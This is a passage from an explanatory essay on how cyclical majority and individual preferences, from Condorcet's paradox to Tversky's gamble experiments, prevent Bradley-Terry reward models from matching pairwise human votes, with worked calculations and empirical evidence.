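Suppose three people each choose one of the six rankings of three answers at random. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle occurs only when the people hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example or the reversals of those three. They can hold either set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle.

The chance of a cyclical majority rises slightly with more people and levels off at about 8.8%. Social choice theorists call this model, in which all rankings are equally likely, impartial culture. It is close to a worst case because opinion is evenly divided on every pair, so chance alone decides each majority, and in a large group the margins are tiny.

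A different calculation treats every possible mix of the six rankings in a population as equally likely. In one such mix, 40% of people might hold the ranking A, B, C and 12% might hold each of the other five. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of mixes produce a cycle. This figure includes mixes with large majorities as well as near-ties, but nothing suggests that real populations are spread evenly over all possible mixes.

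The chance of a cycle grows quickly as answers are added. If n is divisible by 3, n answers can be split into n/3 separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, a person's ranking of one group gives no information about their ranking of another, so the groups are independent. With three voters, the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 16% for nine answers and more than half for 39. These are low estimates, because the calculation covers only some of the possible triples (3 of 84 for nine answers). Liu and colleagues extend the proof to any number of voters from three upwards. They show that the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for fixed positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially as n grows.

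However, the average share of triples that are cyclical does not grow with the number of answers. With three random voters it is always 1 in 18, so nine answers have on average 4.7 cyclical triples and 79.3 consistent ones. As the number of answers grows, it becomes almost certain that no scores can match every majority, but this does not mean that the best scores get a larger share of the majorities wrong.

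Independence is also doubtful for real answers. If 39 answers are rewordings of five basic ones, a person who likes one version will probably like the others, so the 13 groups no longer give 13 separate chances of a cycle.

### Small panels drawn from a population without cycles

If all rankings were equally likely, no answer would be better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for the Luce model, which allows some answers to be more popular. Each answer i has a positive weight λi. A person ranks the answers from the top down, picking each one from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the chance of a cycle again approaches one exponentially as the number of answers grows.

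The win rates in this model have a simple form, which follows from another way of generating the same rankings. Each person draws a random waiting time for each answer and ranks the answers from the shortest wait to the longest. The waiting time for answer i follows an exponential distribution with rate λi, so it exceeds t with probability exp(−λi t). Answer i beats answer j if i arrives at some time t while j is still to come. Adding up over all times gives

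P(i beats j) = ∫₀^∞ λi exp(−λi t) exp(−λj t) dt = λi/(λi + λj).

The formula does not depend on the other answers. If each score is the logarithm of the weight, ri = ln λi, the formula becomes exp(ri)/[exp(ri) + exp(rj)], which is the Bradley-Terry model.

In the whole population, the answer with the larger weight therefore always wins the majority, so no cycle is possible. A reward model with unlimited votes and unconstrained scores would predict every win rate exactly. The theorem's cycles occur in panels of m people drawn from this population, whose majorities can differ from the population's by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues call such a difference misrepresentation.

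Take three answers with weights 3, 2 and 1. In the population, A beats B with 60% of votes, B beats C with 67%, and A beats C with 75%. The chance that a panel's majorities form a cycle depends on its size:

| Voters | Equal weights | Weights 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 101 | 8.7% | below 0.03% |
| Whole population | every pair tied | no cycle |

Adding voters removes the cycles unless the weights are equal. In that case, the underlying preferences are exact ties, which a reward model represents correctly by giving every answer the same score.

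Liu and colleagues show that a given triple of answers is cyclical with a probability of at least (a²/6b²)^m, where a is the smallest weight, b is the largest and m is the number of voters, so the bound shrinks as the panel grows. With five voters and b twice as large as a, the bound is about one in 8 million, and the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only at about 17 million answers. The true chance is much higher, especially when many answers have nearly equal weights, which is also when picking the wrong answer matters least.

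Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models are "fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences". That holds if the goal is to capture the panel's own majority preferences, as it might be when a committee of five decides how a chatbot should behave. But if the goal is to capture the preferences of the population the panel comes from, the second theorem does not support the conclusion, because it assumes a population that a reward model can represent perfectly.

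Majorities in a population can form a cycle only if the population departs from a single Luce model, for example because it contains groups with different tastes. Suppose one third of people follow the model with weights 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C. Another third give those weights to B, C and A, and the last third to C, A and B. A then gets 75% of the votes against B in the first and third groups and 10% in the second, so it wins with 53.3% overall. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each group fits the Bradley-Terry model, but the population as a whole has a cycle, and collecting more votes from it would not remove the cycle.

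### A cycle somewhere and a cycle at the top

A cycle among poor answers matters little to a developer who wants the chatbot to give the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. A beats B with 51% of votes, B beats C with 51%, and C beats A with 54%. D is the majority winner, beating A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51%. No scores can match every majority because A, B and C form a cycle, but D also has the highest average win rate, so a fitted reward model would put it first.

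More generally, if there are no ties, the answers divide into levels. Each level is either a single answer or a group that forms a cycle, and every answer beats all those on lower levels. If the top level has a single answer, that answer is the majority winner. Otherwise there is no majority winner, because each answer in the top level loses to another in that level.

Random rankings often produce this more serious kind of cycle too. In simulations with 25 voters under impartial culture, there was no majority winner 8.4% of the time with three answers and 47.5% with ten. Liu and colleagues prove that in the Luce model, if the weights stay between fixed limits and the panel has a fixed size of at least three, the chance of a majority winner falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three voters and like 1/n for any even number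 of voters. The chance still goes to zero if fewer than half of the panel have arbitrary rankings.

The same objection applies here, because the answer with the largest weight is the majority winner in the population behind the panel, however many answers there are. The theorem assumes a fixed panel and a growing number of answers, so each extra answer is another chance for a few voters to overrule the population's favourite. Liu and colleagues caution that in practice people usually rank only a few answers.

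### Preferences that cannot form a cycle

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Answers could be ordered by length, for example, if some people want a short answer and others a long one, but nobody likes both extremes better than the middle.

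With a short, a medium and a long answer, single-peakedness means that nobody ranks the medium one last. Suppose a majority prefers the short answer to the medium one. Everyone in that majority must rank them short, medium, long, because any other ranking with short above medium would put medium last. The same majority therefore prefers short to long, which rules out a cycle in which short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same argument, starting from a majority for long over medium, rules out the reverse cycle. In Condorcet's example, each of the three answers comes last on one ballot, so no arrangement of the answers on a line makes all the ballots single-peaked.

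When preferences are single-peaked, some ranking matches every majority, but a reward model may still not learn that ranking. It doesn't learn it from the five voters in the earlier example, whose preferences are single-peaked on the line A, B, C.

Answers usually differ in more than length. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) explains that when options vary along several dimensions, the known guarantee of a majority winner requires voters' ideal points to lie symmetrically around a centre, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. Without this symmetry, a cycle can extend across all the options. The theory therefore allows cycles in most realistic settings, but how often they occur has to be measured from data.

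### How often elections produce cycles

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 400,000 people had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties where the ratings were equal. A ranking made this way can't contain a cycle, so any cycle had to come from combining the rankings, as in Condorcet's example.

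A cycle prevented a majority winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also counted cycles below the winner and found 5 cyclical triples among 8,099, or 0.06%. Impartial culture predicts about 700.

To check whether chance had hidden some cycles, the researchers redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle at the top. Close races alone were not enough to produce cycles. In the Netherlands in 2017, the conservative VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 respondents to 368, and the centrist D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327. A cycle could have arisen if both results had flipped. But the only strict ranking that supports both reversals is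 GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which puts the centrist party last, and only 50 of 938 respondents held it.

That Dutch survey showed no cycles, even though only about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three parties, so not everyone has to fit Black's condition. Nor does politics have to have a single dimension, since two or three were enough to describe the ratings in 83% of the elections. Barbaro and Kurella attribute the result to a shared ideological structure, which makes some rankings much more common than others.

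Earlier evidence was less clear. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Deemen, 2014) reviewed studies of 265 elections, of which 25 (9.4%) had a cycle, and judged the paradox's practical importance "still unsettled". The true rate is probably lower, because researchers have more reason to publish a cycle than its absence. But cycles do occur in large groups. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

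Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs a website for ranked voting, examined 10,354 non-political polls on the site. Cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. This decline is consistent with most cycles coming from small groups, although large and small polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

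These elections show that assuming random rankings can overstate the frequency of cycles more than a hundredfold when preferences have a common structure. Their figures do not give the rate of cycles for chatbot answers, because voters know the parties in advance and can place them on a familiar left–right scale, whereas the answers to a prompt may share no such scale.

In Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Borda winner was also the majority winner in 93.4% of the 253 elections. The two differed in about 17 elections, while one election had a cycle at the top. In these elections, a method that ranks options by average win rate would have departed from the majority's choice far more often because of the Borda count than because of cycles.

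## Worked calculations: what a single score predicts when votes are cyclical

When the majorities form a cycle, some of a reward model's predictions must be wrong. Small examples with three answers show how large the errors are. They assume unlimited votes, spread evenly across the pairs unless stated otherwise, and let each answer's score take any value, so any error comes from using a single score per answer.

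### An even cycle

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, as with Condorcet's three voters. Each answer wins 2/3 of the votes against one of the others and 1/3 against the other, for a total of 1. The fitted scores must predict the same totals. Equal scores do so because they predict 1/2 for each pair, and 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

No other scores fit better. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The loss on that pair is

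−(2/3) ln σ(d) − (1/3) ln σ(−d) = ln(1 + exp(−d)) + d/3.

The other two pairs have the same formula, with gaps r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A). The three gaps sum to zero, so the d/3 terms cancel. The remaining term, ln(1 + exp(−d)), curves upwards, so its average over the three gaps is lowest when every gap is zero. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict 2/3 and have a loss of 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637. The single-score model's loss is higher by 0.057 per vote, which is the excess loss in the example from Dong and colleagues.

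If every majority in the cycle is p instead of 2/3, the last term becomes (1 − p)d, which still cancels. Any given set of scores therefore has the same average loss whether the majorities are 51%, 67% or 99%, or every pair is tied. This means a strong cycle and complete indifference give the same scores and training loss. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock-paper-scissors as the extreme case. All three moves get the same rating, so every prediction is 50%, although paper always beats rock.

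A model can also predict 50% because voters miss a real difference in quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are about equally good from pairs where one answer is much better but voters rarely notice why. For example, votes might split evenly between a correct answer and a fluent one with a subtle error. Repeated votes on the same pair would reveal the cycle, because one answer would get 67% of the votes where the model predicts 50%, but they would not reveal the subtle error, because votes on that pair do split 50–50.

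Equal scores do little harm in reinforcement learning. They leave the chatbot's original probabilities for the three answers unchanged, and a perfectly even cycle gives no reason to favor any one answer. The harm is greater when the cycle is uneven.

### Ten voters and two reversed majorities

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

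Eight of these ten people prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. Adding up each answer's win rates gives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for A, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for C, and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for B. The Borda ranking is therefore A, C, B, and the fitted scores give the same order.

To find the scores, fix C at zero. C's predicted total must equal 1, which happens only if A is as far above C as B is below it. A's score is therefore some number a, and B's is −a. A's predicted total must equal 1.2, so

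σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.2.

Trying a = 0.2 gives 1.149, which is too low, and a = 0.3 gives 1.220, which is too high. The solution is about 0.27.

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63.3% |
| A over C | 40% | 56.7% |
| C over B | 40% | 56.7% |

Each prediction is wrong by 16.7 percentage points, and the predictions reverse two of the three majorities. The average loss is 0.675, compared with an attainable 0.615. On the two reversed pairs the loss is 0.729, which is worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50%. These scores still minimize the average loss because the improvement over 50% on the pair A and B outweighs the added loss on the other two pairs.

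Ranking A first is defensible because no answer beats both of the others, and A's only defeat, to C, is by six votes to four, whereas B loses to A by eight to two. Ranking C above B is harder to defend, because six of the ten people prefer B to C. The sizes of the gaps between the scores are also misleading. If the original chatbot gives all three answers equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives A about 15 times as often as C, although six of the ten people prefer C to A.

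The same pattern has appeared in real results. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to the results of eight Go programs, including two versions of AlphaGo. One relied on a network that judges positions (the value version) and the other on a network that proposes moves (the policy version). The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in all of them, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. The ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance against the value version, and the value version a 58% chance against Zen. Both predictions are on the wrong side of 50%. The other five programs did not cause this, since adding up each program's win rates against the other two gives the same ranking, with 1.3 for the policy version, 1.1 for the value version and 0.6 for Zen.

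### Leaving out one comparison

Now suppose nobody compares A with C. The model has two win rates to fit and two independent score gaps, so it fits both exactly. A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and B's exceeds C's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A's score therefore exceeds C's by 1.792, which gives A a predicted probability of σ(1.792), or 85.7%, of beating C, while the true share is 40%. The product rule gives the same prediction, since multiplying odds of 4 by odds of 1.5 gives odds of 6.

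The training data doesn't reveal this error, because the loss on the two observed pairs is as low as any model could achieve. Reinforcement learning makes the error much larger. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of producing A rather than C by 6¹⁰, about 60 million.

Leaving out a different pair changes the ranking:

| Missing pair | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
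|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A beats C: 85.7% | 40% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B: 85.7% | 40% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A: 69.2% | 20% |
| None | A, C, B | | |

The same ten people produce four different rankings, and any of the three answers can come first. The model fits its data perfectly in each of the first three rows.

Uneven vote counts can change the ranking even when no pair is missing. Suppose people compare A with B and B with C equally often, but A with C at a different rate. We can find where the ranking changes by weighting each pair in the balance equations by its number of votes. B and C tie when A–C gets one third as many votes as each of the other pairs, and with fewer the ranking is A, B, C. A and C tie when A–C gets twice as many votes as each of the other pairs, and with more C comes first. A developer could therefore change the top answer by collecting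 more votes on A–C, even if nobody's opinion changed.

When the win rates violate the product rule, the scores depend on which pairs are compared. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove this in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, using sets of comparisons that connect all the answers without forming a loop. In such a set there is only one path between any two answers, and the gap between their scores is the sum of the log-odds along it. If every such set gave the same scores, the gaps between those scores would match the log-odds of every pair, and the product rule would hold. So when the rule fails, at least two sets must give different scores. Hamilton and colleagues call the result surprising because people who use Elo ratings tend to assume that enough varied games will reveal each player's true strength.

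Missing pairs are normal in reward-model data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast two uses of the formula. A leaderboard with 130 chatbots had more than 1.7 million votes, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers have only about N/2 votes. The network has to infer the other comparisons from similar answers to other prompts. If it has learned that people prefer analogies to plain answers and plain answers to long ones, its scores imply that people prefer analogies to long answers by an even wider margin. When preferences among these types of answer are cyclical, that inference can fail in the same way as the prediction for A and C.

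### The part of the votes that scores can express

The log-odds of all the pairs can be split into a score part, which consists of differences between scores, and a remaining circular part. No set of scores can express any of the circular part. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) brought this split from a branch of geometry to the study of rankings.

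When every pair carries equal weight, an answer's score is the average of its log-odds against all the answers, counting zero for the answer against itself. For the ten voters, A's log-odds are 1.386 against B and −0.405 against C, so its score is (1.386 − 0.405 + 0)/3 = 0.327. B's score is −0.327 and C's is zero.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |
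| B over C | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| Sum | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |

The circular part is the same on every step around the triangle. On the steps from B to C and from C to A, it is larger than the score part and has the opposite sign, so the scores reverse those two majorities.

In the even cycle, each answer's log-odds are 0.693 against one rival and −0.693 against the other, so each answer's average is zero. The score part is therefore zero, and the log-odds consist entirely of the circular part.

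The last row gives the triangle sum that Dong and colleagues use, which must be zero for scores to reproduce the votes. It is 2.197 for the ten voters and 2.079 for the even cycle, so both fail the test. For the ten voters, the sum also equals the error, in log-odds, on the unseen pair. The model predicted 1.792 for A over C, but the actual value was −0.405, a difference of 2.197. The same holds whichever pair is missing.

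Jiang and colleagues compare the test to currency trading. If a trader can change euros into dollars, dollars into yen and yen back into euros at a profit, no list of prices can match all three exchange rates. For the ten voters, the product of the odds around the triangle is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, but scores can match the odds only if the product is 1.

The votes in the earlier example, where A beats both rivals with 60% of votes and B beats C with 90%, fail the test without forming a cycle. The circular part is as large as it is for the ten voters, but the score part is larger. The circular part accounts for about 31% of the total squared log-odds in this example, compared with 72% for the ten voters and 100% for the even cycle.

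Xing shows that votes can have a circular part even if everyone agrees on what the answers are worth. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but voters notice the difference between B and C far more readily than the other differences. A then wins about 60% of votes against each rival, and B wins about 88% against C. In each pair, the majority favours the better answer, but the fitted scores put B above A. The votes reflect both the size of a difference and how easily voters notice it, and the reward model treats both as differences in quality.

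For n answers, the circular part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions, according to Okahara and colleagues. That is 1 dimension for three answers and 28 for nine. Nine answers form 84 triangles, but it is enough to check the 28 that contain one chosen answer. If those have no circular part, neither do the other 56.

Checking triangles may not be enough if some pairs are missing. For example, if people compare six answers only with their neighbours in a ring, there are no triangles to check, but the log-odds around the ring may still not sum to zero. Jiang and colleagues treat such longer loops as a separate component of the circular part. The test cannot be applied within a prompt if the data set has only one pair per prompt, because one pair cannot form a loop.

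The triangle sum can also differ from zero by chance. With three evenly matched answers and 100 independent votes on each pair, the difference is typically about 0.35. With ten votes per pair, it is about 1.1, so a sum of 2.2 from a random sample of that size would be weak evidence about the wider population.

Data can pass the test because of how developers paired the answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if developers draw the winning answer from one source and the losing answer independently from another, the data always fit the Bradley-Terry model. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to come from the winning source than from the losing one. A developer who labels a strong chatbot's answers as winners and a weak chatbot's as losers would find no circular part,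 even if people's own choices between those answers would have been cyclical.

The fitted scores are close to the score part but not identical. The gap between A and C is 0.27 in the fit and 0.33 in the score part, because training matches probabilities while the split uses log-odds. Okahara and colleagues note that even balanced data do not remove this difference when votes record only which answer won. The difference can change the ranking. If A beats B and C with 60% each and B beats C with 78%, the fitted scores put A first because it has the higher average win rate (60% against 59%), while the score part puts B first because it has the higher average log-odds.

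The size of the circular part gives a quick estimate of the extra loss. For probabilities near 50%, a small error in log-odds adds a loss of about one eighth of the error squared. Xing proves that the extra loss of the best scores is therefore about one eighth of the average squared circular part. This estimate is 0.060 for the even cycle and 0.067 for the ten voters, while the exact figures are 0.057 and 0.060. The rule is exact only for small log-odds, but it was also accurate to about 10% on votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

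### What accuracy and calibration reveal

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new votes in which the higher-scoring answer wins. For the ten voters, the fitted ranking agrees with 80% of votes between A and B but 40% on each of the other two pairs, an average of 53.3%.

| Method | Even cycle | Ten voters |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted scores | 50% | 53.3% |
| Best linear order | 55.6% | 60% |
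| Each pair's majority | 66.7% | 66.7% |

For the ten voters, the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B each agree with 60% of the votes, the most any ranking can reach. The fitted scores are 13.4 points less accurate than following the majority on each pair. Half of that gap, 6.7 points, comes from having to use a ranking at all, and the other half comes from fitting the wrong one. A different training rule could recover only the second half. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores is easy. Finding the ranking that agrees with the most votes is also easy for three answers, but Jiang and colleagues describe the general problem as computationally intractable.

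A developer could not infer from an accuracy of 53% that the votes are cyclical, because noisy voters, similar answers or a poorly trained network could produce the same figure. The developer would need several votes on the same pairs to find out that 67% was possible. Those votes would also allow a stricter test, which compares the fitted ranking with the majority verdict on each pair. The ranking matches the majority on only one pair in three.

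A model is calibrated if, for example, events it predicts with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. In the even cycle, the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the two answers in each pair appear in random order, the one shown first wins half the votes, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong by 16.7 percentage points on every pair.

Fitted scores predict the right total number of wins for every answer, so checking each answer separately does not reveal the errors either. For the ten voters, A's predicted and actual average win rates are both 60%. Rescaling the scores, a common repair for overconfident models, cannot reduce the loss because training has already found the scale that minimizes it.

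Grouping predictions by their size would reveal the problem for the ten voters alone. Where the model predicts about 57%, the answer wins only 40% of votes, and where it predicts 63%, the answer wins 80%. But a developer pools thousands of prompts, and the errors can cancel. Suppose people vote like the ten voters on half the prompts, while on the other half A wins 47% against B, A wins 73% against C, and C wins 73% against B. Each answer's win total is the same in both halves, so the fitted scores don't change. Overall, predictions of 56.7% come true 56.5% of the time, and predictions of 63.3% come true 63.5% of the time. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated, yet within each half its prediction for every pair is off by at least 16 points.

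The reliable check compares predicted and actual vote shares for each pair, with enough votes per pair to rule out chance. It does not work on data sets with only one vote per pair.

### Why more votes or a larger network do not help

The calculations already assume unlimited votes, so collecting more cannot remove the errors. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average training loss is a constant plus the extra loss from wrong predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the even cycle, the constant is 0.637 and the extra loss is 0.057. More votes bring the fitted scores closer to the ones that minimise this total, but they do not lower the minimum.

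The test used a small neural network, 16 artificial items and two sets of votes. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other had the same best-fitting scores, but its win rates were altered so that no scores could fit them exactly.

| Number of votes | Average error, votes that scores can fit | Average error, votes that scores cannot fit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
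| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

In both cases the network's scores moved steadily towards the best-fitting ones, but the predicted win rates stayed much less accurate for the altered votes. The error for those votes was still falling slowly at the largest sample, so the experiment does not show exactly where it levels off, though the theory shows that it cannot reach zero.

A larger network does not help because the examples already allow any score for any answer, and a network with one output per answer can do no more than that. In practice, a larger network may reduce other errors, such as treating different answers as similar. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural reward model's predictions approach the true win rates as votes accumulate. Their proof assumes that every answer has a true value and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. These assumptions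 rule out a circular part in the votes, so the result does not conflict with the calculations here.

Removing the error requires changing the network's inputs or outputs. If the network also received each voter's group, it could learn a separate ranking for each of the three groups, none of which contains a cycle. Alternatively, it could take both answers together and predict the vote between them. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a pairwise preference model that adds a circular term to the usual difference of scores. For the ten voters, a circular term of 0.732 on each step of the triangle would correct all three predictions. The corrected predictions would still not determine which answer the chatbot should give, because each answer loses to another by a majority.

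## Laboratory experiments: whether individual people have cyclical preferences

If cycles arose only from pooling different people's votes, a reward model given each voter's identity could avoid them by learning one ranking per person. That would not work if a single person's preferences form a cycle. Psychologists have looked for such cycles since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. They repeat each choice many times because people often choose differently when they see the same pair again, so three choices made once can form a cycle by chance.

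### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily see a difference of 25 cents but not a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference in chances and take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles. But the chances for A and E differ by 4/24, so the same people would notice the difference and take E. They would then prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, D to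 E, and E to A.

Tversky illustrates this rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, with an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. Suppose three applicants score 100, 103 and 106 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score unless the scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the employer picks the one with more experience. The employer therefore prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by 6 points.

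Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight whose choices showed signs of the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the two gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to hide the repetition, and played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction.

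The choices of one participant show the effect clearly:

| Steps between the gambles | Share choosing the larger prize | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as A and B) | 81% | 82% |
| 2 (such as A and C) | 65% | 64% |
| 3 (such as A and D) | 42.5% | 40% |
| 4 (A and E) | 15% | 20% |

The fitted shares come from a model that Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) applied to these data in *Violations of transitive preference*. For this participant, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize are 2.52 − 0.98d, where d is the number of steps, so the preference fades gradually and then reverses instead of switching at a threshold. Across Tversky's data and four repetitions of the experiment, the gradual model explained cyclical choices better for 23 people and the threshold model did so for two, while the comparison was undecided for nine. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices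 fit the threshold rule.

A Bradley-Terry model predicts this participant's choices poorly. The participant chose each gamble in 46% to 54% of its comparisons with the other four, so the fitted scores are almost equal and every predicted probability lies between 44% and 56%. The fitted ranking is B, A, E, D, C, which agrees with only 42% of the participant's choices, while random guessing would agree with 50% on average. Always predicting the participant's more frequent choice on each pair would be right 72% of the time.

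Tversky also worked out which ways of comparing options can produce cycles. Suppose a person compares A and B one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. The person prefers A if

φ₁(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + φ₂(u₂(A) − u₂(B)) + … > 0,

where uᵢ is the value of an option on attribute i and φᵢ gives the weight of a difference on that attribute. If every φᵢ is proportional to the difference, the sum separates into a total for A minus a total for B, so each option has a score. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which cycles are impossible. Someone who gives large differences more or less than their proportional weight will have cyclical preferences among some set of options. The earlier example of choosing the university that leads on most criteria is an extreme case, because the size of a lead doesn't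 count at all.

Such a set of options may rarely come up. When Tversky gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students, 13 showed the screening pattern on the original set. Six did when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight did when the steps in the prize were reduced to 10 cents. Tversky said he designed the gambles to exploit a shortcut that might serve people well elsewhere.

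### Rankings that change between choices

A person can produce cyclical majorities without having a cyclical preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the venue closest to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the venues are alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. Over a term, the academic chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

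Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. As with a group of consistent voters, the three shares around a cycle add up to at most 2, however often the person's ranking changes. The same limit on the reverse cycle means that they add up to at least 1:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The academic passes, since the three shares sum to exactly 2. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. This person's majority choices still fit the ranking A, B, C, so the triangle test and the search for majority cycles can give opposite results.

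When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle test to Tversky's eight participants, six had shares outside the limits, but the violation was statistically significant for only one and borderline for another. They also tested 107 sets of choices pooled from groups of people, and four failed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. In their own experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets, including a version of Tversky's set with prizes adjusted for inflation. One student failed significantly, on two of the three sets.

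The estimate that the test would detect 77% of violations is based on win rates drawn at random from all those the test is meant to reject. Real violations may be milder and harder to detect. Passing the test also shows only that changing rankings are a possible explanation for the choices.

Ranyard and colleagues found more evidence of cyclical preferences in Tversky's data and the four repetitions, which include one of the data sets from Regenwetter and colleagues. Using improved statistics, they found that three of Tversky's eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, whereas an influential 1985 reanalysis had found only one. Of the 90 people with usable data, 26 were best described by a model that violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle test. Another 15 were best described by one that violates only weak stochastic transitivity, so changing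 rankings could still account for their win rates. These proportions are somewhat inflated, because 13 of the 90 took part only after showing signs of cycles in a preliminary session.

The cycles were also fairly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used preliminary sessions or separate sets of choices to identify 29 people likely to violate weak stochastic transitivity. A model with such violations fit best for 19 of them, compared with four of the 31 people for whom they predicted no violation, a larger difference than chance alone would produce.

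Rankings that change over time cause the same errors in a reward model as cyclical preferences, but the remedy is different. Adding the day of the week to the model's input would remove the academic's cycle, just as adding the voter's group can for a divided population. Adding such information doesn't help if the person's preferences are cyclical at a single moment.

### Separating mistakes from preferences

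Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that the triangle test can reject transitive preferences and accept cyclical ones. The shares of 90%, 90% and 70% that fail the test could come from someone who always ranks the options A, B, C but makes mistakes on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. Now suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C for the rest. This person's preferences are cyclical two thirds of the time, but the shares choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are each two thirds, which pass the test and contain no majority cycle.

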